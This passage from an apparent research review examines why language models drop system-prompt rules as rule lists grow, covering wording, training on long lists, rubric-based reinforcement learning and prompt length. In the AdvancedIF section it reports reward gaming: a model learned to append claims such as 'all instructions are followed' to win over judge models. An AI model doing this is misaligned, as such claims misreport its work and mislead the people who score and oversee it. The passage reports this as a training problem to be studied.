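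The wording was the same throughout, so it can't explain that fall by itself. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, but the agent still included the comment in 55% of the functions that followed, so it hadn't abandoned the rule permanently. McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis and recommends an independent replication. Later functions may also differ from earlier ones in ways unrelated to how much the agent has already written.

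Another of McMillan's observations suggests that salience has limits. The agent explicitly mentioned the rule in about 10% of sessions, which shows that it had noticed the rule. Compliance was higher in those sessions, 72.0% against 62.8%, but the agent still left out the comment in 28% of functions.

### The same requirement in different words

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested the effect of wording alone by stating a rule that required an exact count in six equivalent forms. One form with "avoid" had a pass rate 20.5 percentage points below that of the plain positive form, but another form with "avoid" did almost as well as the positive one.

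So the negative word alone wasn't the problem. In a follow-up with nine models, making the positive sentence longer lowered the score by 6.7 points, and putting the target later in the sentence lowered it by 18.2, to only 2.9 points above the worst "avoid" form. Every version was equally exact, so a change in phrasing that a human reader would hardly notice can determine whether models follow the rule in about a fifth of their replies.

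This helps to explain why studies disagree about negative wording. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of the mechanism behind failed prohibitions, reports that models only partly suppress what an instruction forbids, even when they evidently understand it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), which compares ways to write policies in configuration files, prohibitions did significantly worse than direct instructions for two combinations of agent and model. But *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which explicit prohibitions were the only rules that improved an agent's performance when given alone. Task performance and compliance are different measures, so both findings can be right.

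This is consistent with the finding that bans on particular words hold up well under load. Those experiments compared different requirements rather than different wordings of the same one, and a ban on "unfortunately" has no natural positive version. Larkway's ban on bullet points could be reworded as "write in plain paragraphs", which asks for nearly the same thing. Rule 4 uses both forms, which is probably sensible while nobody knows which works better for a given model.

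Giving a reason for an instruction made little difference to compliance. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* found that Claude Opus 5's compliance was 78.0% with direct instructions and 77.2% when the instruction came with an explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 did better without a reason, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did better with one. A reason might still help a model judge unusual cases, such as whether Larkway's weather ban covers a question about what to pack, but a compliance rate on clear cases wouldn't show that.

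Conditional wording did worse than both, at 64.2% for Opus 5. But in Huang and colleagues' coding tasks, models obeyed conditional rules slightly more often than plain commands. Those conditional rules differed from the commands in content, so the newer comparison is better evidence about wording. It suggests that operators should use conditional wording only for rules that have a condition. "When you reply to a customer, write in plain paragraphs" adds a clause for the model to interpret but no information.

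The verb in a rule affects whether some models comply, but has little effect on others. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested a regulation with seven verbs of varying strength, running each version 25 times. GPT-OSS complied every time under all seven. Qwen 3.5's compliance stayed high until the regulation only "encouraged" compliance and mentioned no enforcement, when it fell to 64%. Grok and DeepSeek mostly complied when the regulator "expects" something, but their compliance dropped abruptly with weaker verbs.

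These may not be failures, because a person who is only encouraged to do something may decline. The same applies to penalties. Gemini complied 36 points less often when a medium-sized penalty was called a "charge" than when it was called a "fine", and a charge is easier to read as a price for permission. Changing the verb or the noun changed the rule's meaning as well as its force. For Larkway, this means a rule that begins "we recommend" may fail because the model treated it as optional.

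### Vague and exact rules under load

None of these experiments settles whether an exact rule lasts longer than a vague one, because none varies both how exact the rules are and how many there are. Mittal combined a reminder with longer lists, and Eliav combined four layouts with up to 160 rules, but neither varied how exact the rules were.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested eight kinds of safety policy at three levels of clarity, with three phrasings of each, for 72 system prompts in all. The vague versions of one policy included "Respond helpfully and directly when you can." The study properly varied specificity, but each prompt contained only one policy, so it can't show whether clarity matters more when a prompt contains many rules.

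Precise wording doesn't guarantee compliance. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's own coding setup, agents kept predicting that quick jobs would take hours, so he added a rule that gave one to five minutes as the normal estimate. The rule didn't change Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates. This is more an anecdote than a measurement, since the test had three runs per condition and used one person's files.

A study that did vary both would also have to score vague and exact rules fairly. Suppose a model really follows a vague rule and an exact rule equally often, in 95% of replies when each is alone and in 60% when the prompt is long. A program checks the exact rule without error, while a judge model misjudges the vague one in 10% of cases.

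| Rule | Measured alone (%) | Measured in a long prompt (%) | Measured fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, checked by a program | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Vague, checked by a judge | 86 | 58 | 28 |

Models appear to obey the exact rule better in both prompts, but only because it is easier to check. The vague rule appears less sensitive to load for the same reason.

Larkway could avoid this by testing the plain, emphasised and specific versions of rule 1 both alone and among 80 other rules, then asking people to rate the tone of each reply without telling them which version produced it. The ratings would measure what Larkway wants from the rule, while counting exclamation marks would measure only whether the model followed the new wording.

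Existing results show that vagueness can't explain the whole order in which rules fail. Vasileva's sentence-count rule is as exact as her ban on one word, but adding other rules lowered compliance with it far more. Averaged over all list lengths, the gap between the two rules was 36 points. Clumsy wording might explain part of that gap, since equivalent phrasings of an exact count can differ by 20 points, but the sentence rule's wording was good enough for a perfect score when it was the only rule.

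## Are models trained on prompts too short for deployment?

A model may also break a clearly worded rule because its training never included a prompt like Larkway's. If each post-training example contains three rules, training doesn't penalize a method that works with three rules but fails with 30, so the model can keep using it.

### Four kinds of missing practice

Training examples can differ from an operator's prompt in several ways, and each should lead to a different failure.

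| What the examples lack | What should fail in deployment | What training should help |
|---|---|---|
| Long lists of rules | Rules of every type, once the list outgrows those in training | More rules in prompts of the same length |
| Long prompts | Even a single rule, once enough other text surrounds it | Longer prompts with the same few rules |
| Some types of rule | Those types, perhaps even when given alone | Examples of the missing types |
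| Unusual rules | Rules that ordinary examples seldom resemble, such as the weather ban (5) | Rules that ask for something out of the ordinary |

If training examples lack certain types of rules, or unusual rules, that explains a low single-rule pass rate more easily than it explains load sensitivity. Explaining why a model follows a rule alone but drops it when given many others requires a further assumption, that practice makes a rule easier to combine with other work. The lack of unusual rules also overlaps with the habit explanation, since *Inverse IFEval* traces habits to the uniform style of training examples.

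Long lists could teach models to reconcile particular rules that rarely appear together in short ones. Suppose a training set draws its rules at random from 25 types, the number in IFEval. With three different types per example, any given pair, such as a word limit and a required closing sentence, appears in 1% of examples, or 300 in a set of 30,000. With 13 types per example, it appears in 26%, or 7,800. A shortage of long lists could therefore be one reason why compatible rules interfere with each other.

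### How far apart are training and deployment?

Mu and colleagues collected system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where subscribers can use chatbots that other people have customised, and from HuggingChat, a free service with similar assistants. The prompts in their experiments averaged 5.1 guardrails, and those from the GPT Store tended to have more.

The dataset excludes prompts with no guardrails, which raises that average, and extremely long prompts, which lowers it. Instructions on tone or humour don't count as guardrails. The prompts also come from people who shared a chatbot publicly, so they are weak evidence about a help desk whose prompt a legal department has been adding to for years.

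In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that most public datasets for complex instructions have three to five rules per example, and that they know of none with more than ten. If both figures are right, the average shared chatbot has about as many rules as a typical public training example, and the mismatch would matter only for operators with longer prompts.

Commercial models could be trained on quite different data. OpenAI has published a paper on training its models to prioritize system prompts over user messages, but Mu and colleagues found little information in it about the training examples. They found only a high-level overview in Meta's reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

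To test longer lists of rules, Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a real chatbot, a pirate adventure game set in Amsterdam, and added between one and 20 rules, each requiring the model to output specific text under a certain condition. They then sent messages that triggered the rules one at a time, and counted a conversation as a pass only if the model responded correctly to every message. They ran 100 conversations at each list length with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. For all five models, the pass rate approached zero as the list grew.

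This pass rate requires the model to follow every rule, so it would fall steeply with longer lists even if the model followed each rule as reliably as before. Each added rule also lengthens the conversation by a message. The test shows that an operator can't count on 20 conditional rules all working, at least with models from 2024 and early 2025, but not that any one rule became harder to follow or that training on longer lists would have helped.

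### Realistic prompts helped less than bad examples

Mu and colleagues also trained models on better data. They started with 1,850 system prompts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about ten user messages for each, half of which conflicted with the prompt's rules. They then collected GPT-4o's answers. Some of the prompts were unusual, such as one that told the model to play Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour who could answer only with quacks and descriptions of what he was doing.

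They mixed these answers with data from seven other sources, including tool use and real conversations. For comparison, they trained the same base models on an equal number of examples with generic system prompts, such as an instruction to give "a detailed and long answer". They then trained some models further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Many of the worse answers came from Mistral 7B, a small model that often failed to follow the system prompt.

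| Base model | Generic prompts | Realistic mixture | Realistic mixture, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.9 | 46.0 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2 | 35.6 | 56.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.1 | 31.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.4 | 37.7 | 56.9 |

*Pass rates on 239 handwritten test cases, in per cent.*

The researchers tested the models on 14 system prompts they had kept out of training. The realistic mixture raised the pass rate by an average of 9 points, and DPO raised it by another 18. The first gain fits the idea that models need practice with prompts like those in deployment, although the mixture also differed from the generic one in its tasks and answer quality. The second, larger gain doesn't fit as well, because the DPO pairs used the same kind of prompts as the earlier stage but added examples of broken rules.

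A second test put 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, into the conversation and checked whether the model still followed its system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, already a finished chat model, passed 61.9% of these cases, but only 29.2% after further training on the realistic mixture. Seven of the mixture's eight sources contain conversations with a single user message, so the model may have lost some of its ability to handle longer ones, which would fit the training account. But DPO by itself raised the score to 83.3%, using pairs that also came from single-message sources. Training on short conversations can evidently still help a model follow its system prompt in longer ones.

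After both stages of training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still passed only 66.9% of the handwritten cases, slightly more than GPT-4o but well below o3-mini's 83.3%. Adding a list of banned words still made the cases significantly harder. Mu and colleagues suggest that too many guardrails overwhelm a model's "working memory", but even without such a limit, an extra rule would tend to lower the share of cases in which a model follows every rule. They removed the extremely long prompts before training, so their results don't show how training on such prompts would affect a model. They also didn't report results on the adventure-game test for the models they trained.

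### Training with 13 rules at a time

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of the number of rules more directly. They took about 30,000 training examples from the public dataset Tülu 3 Persona IF and looked for requirements that each answer already met, such as its length, opening words or style. They added some of those requirements to the instruction. Four language models answered the expanded instruction, and a vote among them picked the best answer. The resulting examples averaged 13.4 rules, and some had more than 30.

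The main test used each instruction with 5, 10 and 15 rules, and then with every rule available for it. The longer lists contained all the rules from the shorter ones.

| Base model and training set | 5 rules | 10 rules | 15 rules | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original examples | 19.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, expanded examples | 18.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original examples | 19.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
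| Qwen2.5 7B, expanded examples | 14.5 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

*Joint pass rates, in per cent.*

Training on long lists didn't help on lists of five rules, and may have hurt slightly, but it roughly doubled the joint pass rate on longer ones. If the training had only made the model better at following instructions in general, it should have helped at every length. This difference is the best evidence that models fail on long lists partly because they were trained on too few of them.

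The individual scores are rough. They are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 test instructions at each length, so a rise from 5.5% to 9.5% would mean eight more successes. The results are steadier for the rules that a judge model checked. With five rules, Qwen satisfied all the judged ones in about 88% of answers after either kind of training. With 15, it did so in 48.5% of answers after training on the original examples and 66.5% after training on the expanded ones.

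A further comparison suggests that better answers from the four newer models did not alone cause the improvement. When Guo and colleagues improved only the answers, Llama's average score stayed at 27.0% and Qwen's fell slightly. When they expanded only the instructions and kept the old answers, which didn't always follow the added rules, both models got much worse. The models improved only when the examples showed many rules together with an answer that followed them.

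They also trained models on lists with no more than 5, 10 or 15 rules, and report that each model did best on tests of about the length it had trained on. This counts against the idea that training enlarges a general capacity, because a model trained on up to 15 rules has had more practice with rules in total and should have done at least as well with five rules as a model trained on up to five. The researchers' summary suggests that models adapt to lists of a particular length. The model trained on the full range of lengths stayed competitive at every length.

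The test instructions came from the same collection as the training examples, so even if the researchers kept them out of training, the models had practised on rules produced by the same process. Two outside tests provide a useful check. Llama's score rose from 73.9% to 76.3% on IFEval and from 55.4% to 57.1% on FollowBench, while Qwen's fell by half a point on IFEval and rose by 2.7 points on FollowBench. Both tests use short lists of rules, so small changes would be expected if models drop rules because their training prompts are too short. But these tests can't show whether the benefit of training on long lists carries over to long lists of a different kind.

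None of this tests lists much longer than those used in training, either. If Larkway wrote 90 rules, that would be about three times as many as in the longest of these training examples.

### Does rewarding complete replies help?

Developers can also train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. He, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in *AdvancedIF*. People wrote the training prompts. One model turned each prompt into a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a second model checked the answers against it.

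For the test, experts wrote 1,645 conversations with rubrics. A judge model, o3-mini, checked each final reply and passed it only if it met every criterion.

| Type of conversation | Criteria per conversation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with many instructions | 7.4 | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| Instructions carried over from earlier messages | 6.1 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| Instructions in a system prompt | 9.8 | 42.4 | 51.5 |

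*Joint pass rates of Llama 4 Maverick, in per cent.*

The average rose by 6.7 points, and system prompts gained the most. That is encouraging for operators, but their low starting point comes partly from the scoring. If criteria failed independently, a model that met all 7.4 criteria 60.7% of the time would meet each one about 93.5% of the time. At that rate, it would meet all 9.8 criteria in a system-prompt conversation 52% of the time. The larger number of criteria therefore accounts for about half of the 18-point gap between these two types. By the same calculation, training raised the rate for each system-prompt criterion from about 91.6% to 93.5%.

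The study doesn't report results by number of rules, so the gain could come from practice with long lists or from better compliance at any length. The gain carried over only modestly to other tests. Maverick's score rose from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, and from 89.9% to 90.0% on IFEval, where there was little room to improve. Part of the gain could come from learning to please the judges. Early in the work, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and He and colleagues had to add criteria that penalised this.

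Their comparison of rewards may be more useful for explaining why a model abandons particular rules. One version gave a reward only when the reply met every criterion, another gave credit for the share it met, and a third averaged the two. On system-prompt conversations, the models trained with these rewards scored 51.5%, 46.5% and 49.5%, respectively. (These scores are safer to compare than the overall averages, because the published average for the third version doesn't match its parts.) With partial credit and ten rules, a model that gives up the hardest rule loses a tenth of the reward, and it may gain more than that if doing so saves effort or avoids another mistake. With an all-or-nothing reward, it loses the whole reward. A developer who trains with partial credit might therefore teach a model to drop hard rules first, although nobody has checked which rules these three versions broke.

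Guo and colleagues added reinforcement learning with partial credit to their own method. Averaged over the four list lengths, the share of answers that passed every program-checked rule rose from 12.5% to 15.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 15.8% for Qwen, but the share that passed every judged rule didn't change for either model. The lists did not get longer, so something other than list length determined which rules benefited.

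### Rules that training never included

A model may be less reliable at following an operator's unusual rule if its training set had no rules of that type. Guo and colleagues tested part of this by training one version of Llama only on rules a program can check, such as length and required keywords, and another only on rules that have to be judged, such as style and background information. Each version did better on the kind of rule it hadn't been trained on than a model trained on the original examples did. Training on both kinds gave the best results.

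So some of what the model learned applied beyond the rules in its examples. But these families are broad, and a model trained on one may already have seen something close to the other. For example, a judged rule about format can require much the same thing as a program-checked one. Pyatkin and colleagues examined the same problem when they studied how training with program-checked rewards generalises. Their test, IFBench, has 300 human-written prompts.

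The *RECAST* examples also contain few unusual rules, because the researchers derived the rules from what existing answers already did. Among the types of rule that a program checked, the three rarest were writing entirely in lower case, writing entirely in capitals and leaving out commas. A model could practise 13 *RECAST* rules at a time and still have little experience of an instruction like Larkway's weather ban. The improvement on long lists is therefore little evidence of how well models will follow the rules that operators most need to state.

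Where a rule appears can matter as much as its content. Mu and colleagues moved IFEval's formatting rules from the user's message into the system prompt and found that models that followed them well in one place didn't always do so in the other. If most rules in the training examples appear in user messages, a model may follow an operator's rules less reliably, even when it is familiar with that type of rule. But a shortage of training examples with rules in the system prompt would affect every rule there, so it can't by itself explain why models drop the closing sentence before they break the word limit.

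### Long text or long list?

Adding rules makes a prompt longer, so if a model fails on Larkway's 90 rules, the cause could be the number of rules or the length of the prompt. Several experiments separate these two effects, but most of them measure recall rather than whether models follow rules.

Kutomanov's review describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which a model reads a stream of updates to named items and then reports the latest value of each. Accuracy fell as the number of items grew, even though the length of the text stayed the same, so text length can't explain the fall. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two items but right less than 5% of the time with 46. A model's size predicted how well it did, but the length of text it could accept didn't.

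Larkway's rules stay the same throughout a conversation, so a model doesn't have to replace old versions with new ones, as it does in Wang and Sun's task. That makes Larkway's task easier in one way, but it is also harder because the model must act on the rules without a question that names them.

Eliav tested the effect of prompt length without adding rules. He generated a fictional world of 8,780 named star systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could have seen in training, and asked five models about it after giving them between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of description. They recalled the facts almost perfectly up to between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, then got sharply worse. Near the limit of what a model could accept, the main failure was refusing to answer, which happened on 79% to 90% of questions. None of the models invented a fact in 5,760 questions about details that weren't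 in the text.

At 20 tokens each, 90 rules take up 1,800 tokens, far below the lengths at which these models lost track of facts. The length of the system prompt alone therefore shouldn't stop a current model from finding a rule in it. But each of Eliav's questions named the thing it asked about. A customer who asks what to pack for Lisbon doesn't use the word "weather", so nothing in the message matches the text of rule 5. *NoLiMa*, another test in Kutomanov's review, removed such matches between question and answer. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of its 13 models were less than half as accurate as on short texts, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Those models are older than Eliav's, so part of the difference in results may be due to improvements in newer models.

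*SEQUOR*, which the same review describes, gave models rules taken from real conversations and tracked how well they followed them for 50 turns. From the first turn to the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% when one rule was in force and by more than 38% when several were. A judge model scored the replies, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

Mu and colleagues found that the form of the added text also matters. Their fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B failed more often as they added unrelated examples spread over several turns, but not as they added the same kind of examples to a single user message. If the model had simply been trained on too little long text, it should have got worse in both cases. The difference suggests that earlier turns do harm by showing the model answering in a way its system prompt doesn't allow, which is closer to imitation than to a problem with length.

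The *RECAST* results support the same conclusion. *RECAST* capped each training example, including its answer, at 4,096 tokens in the first stage, and capped prompts at 1,024 tokens in the reinforcement learning stage. The models still got better with long lists, so they improved without training on long documents.

### Telling practice from capacity

A model may improve after training on long lists of rules for at least two reasons. It may always have been able to follow 15 rules and only needed examples, or it may have had a limit that training raised. An operator can't tell which, because in both cases the model fails before training and succeeds after it. The cause is even harder to identify in commercial models, because outsiders don't know what the training contained. When o3-mini outperforms GPT-4o on system prompts, the cause could be its ability to reason before answering, more practice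 with long prompts, or both.

In a controlled experiment, researchers would train four copies of one open model, each on lists of either 3 or 30 rules in prompts of either 1,000 or 20,000 tokens. Irrelevant product information would fill the longer prompts. Each copy would train on 300,000 rules in total, in either 100,000 examples with 3 rules or 10,000 with 30, so that the copies trained on long lists don't get more practice with rules of every kind. The researchers would then test all four copies on lists of 3, 30 and 120 rules, in both short and long prompts.

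| Explanation | 30-rule training compared with 3-rule training |
|---|---|
| Too little practice with long lists | Much better at 30 rules, with a smaller advantage at 120 |
| A capacity that training enlarges | Better at 30 and at 120, and also at tracking many items in a task without rules |
| A fixed capacity | No better at 30 or at 120 |

The first two outcomes could be hard to tell apart, since a skill learned on 30 rules may partly carry over to 120. The task without rules, such as Wang and Sun's stream of updates, would help to separate them, because a larger general capacity should make a model better at remembering values, while practice in following instructions shouldn't help much. Comparing the copies trained on short and long prompts would show whether models need separate practice on long prompts.

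This still wouldn't explain why one rule fails before another. In existing models, exact sentence counts are among the first rules to fail as a list grows, and word bans are among the last. To test whether practice determines that order, two more copies would train on lists of the same length, one with 50 times as many sentence counts as word bans and the other with the reverse. If it does, the copy with more practice at counting should drop word bans before sentence counts. If sentence counts fail first in both copies, they must be harder to combine with other rules for some reason that more practice doesn't remove.

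The training examples for such an experiment needn't cost much. Guo and colleagues estimate that they spent about $175 on building their 30,000.
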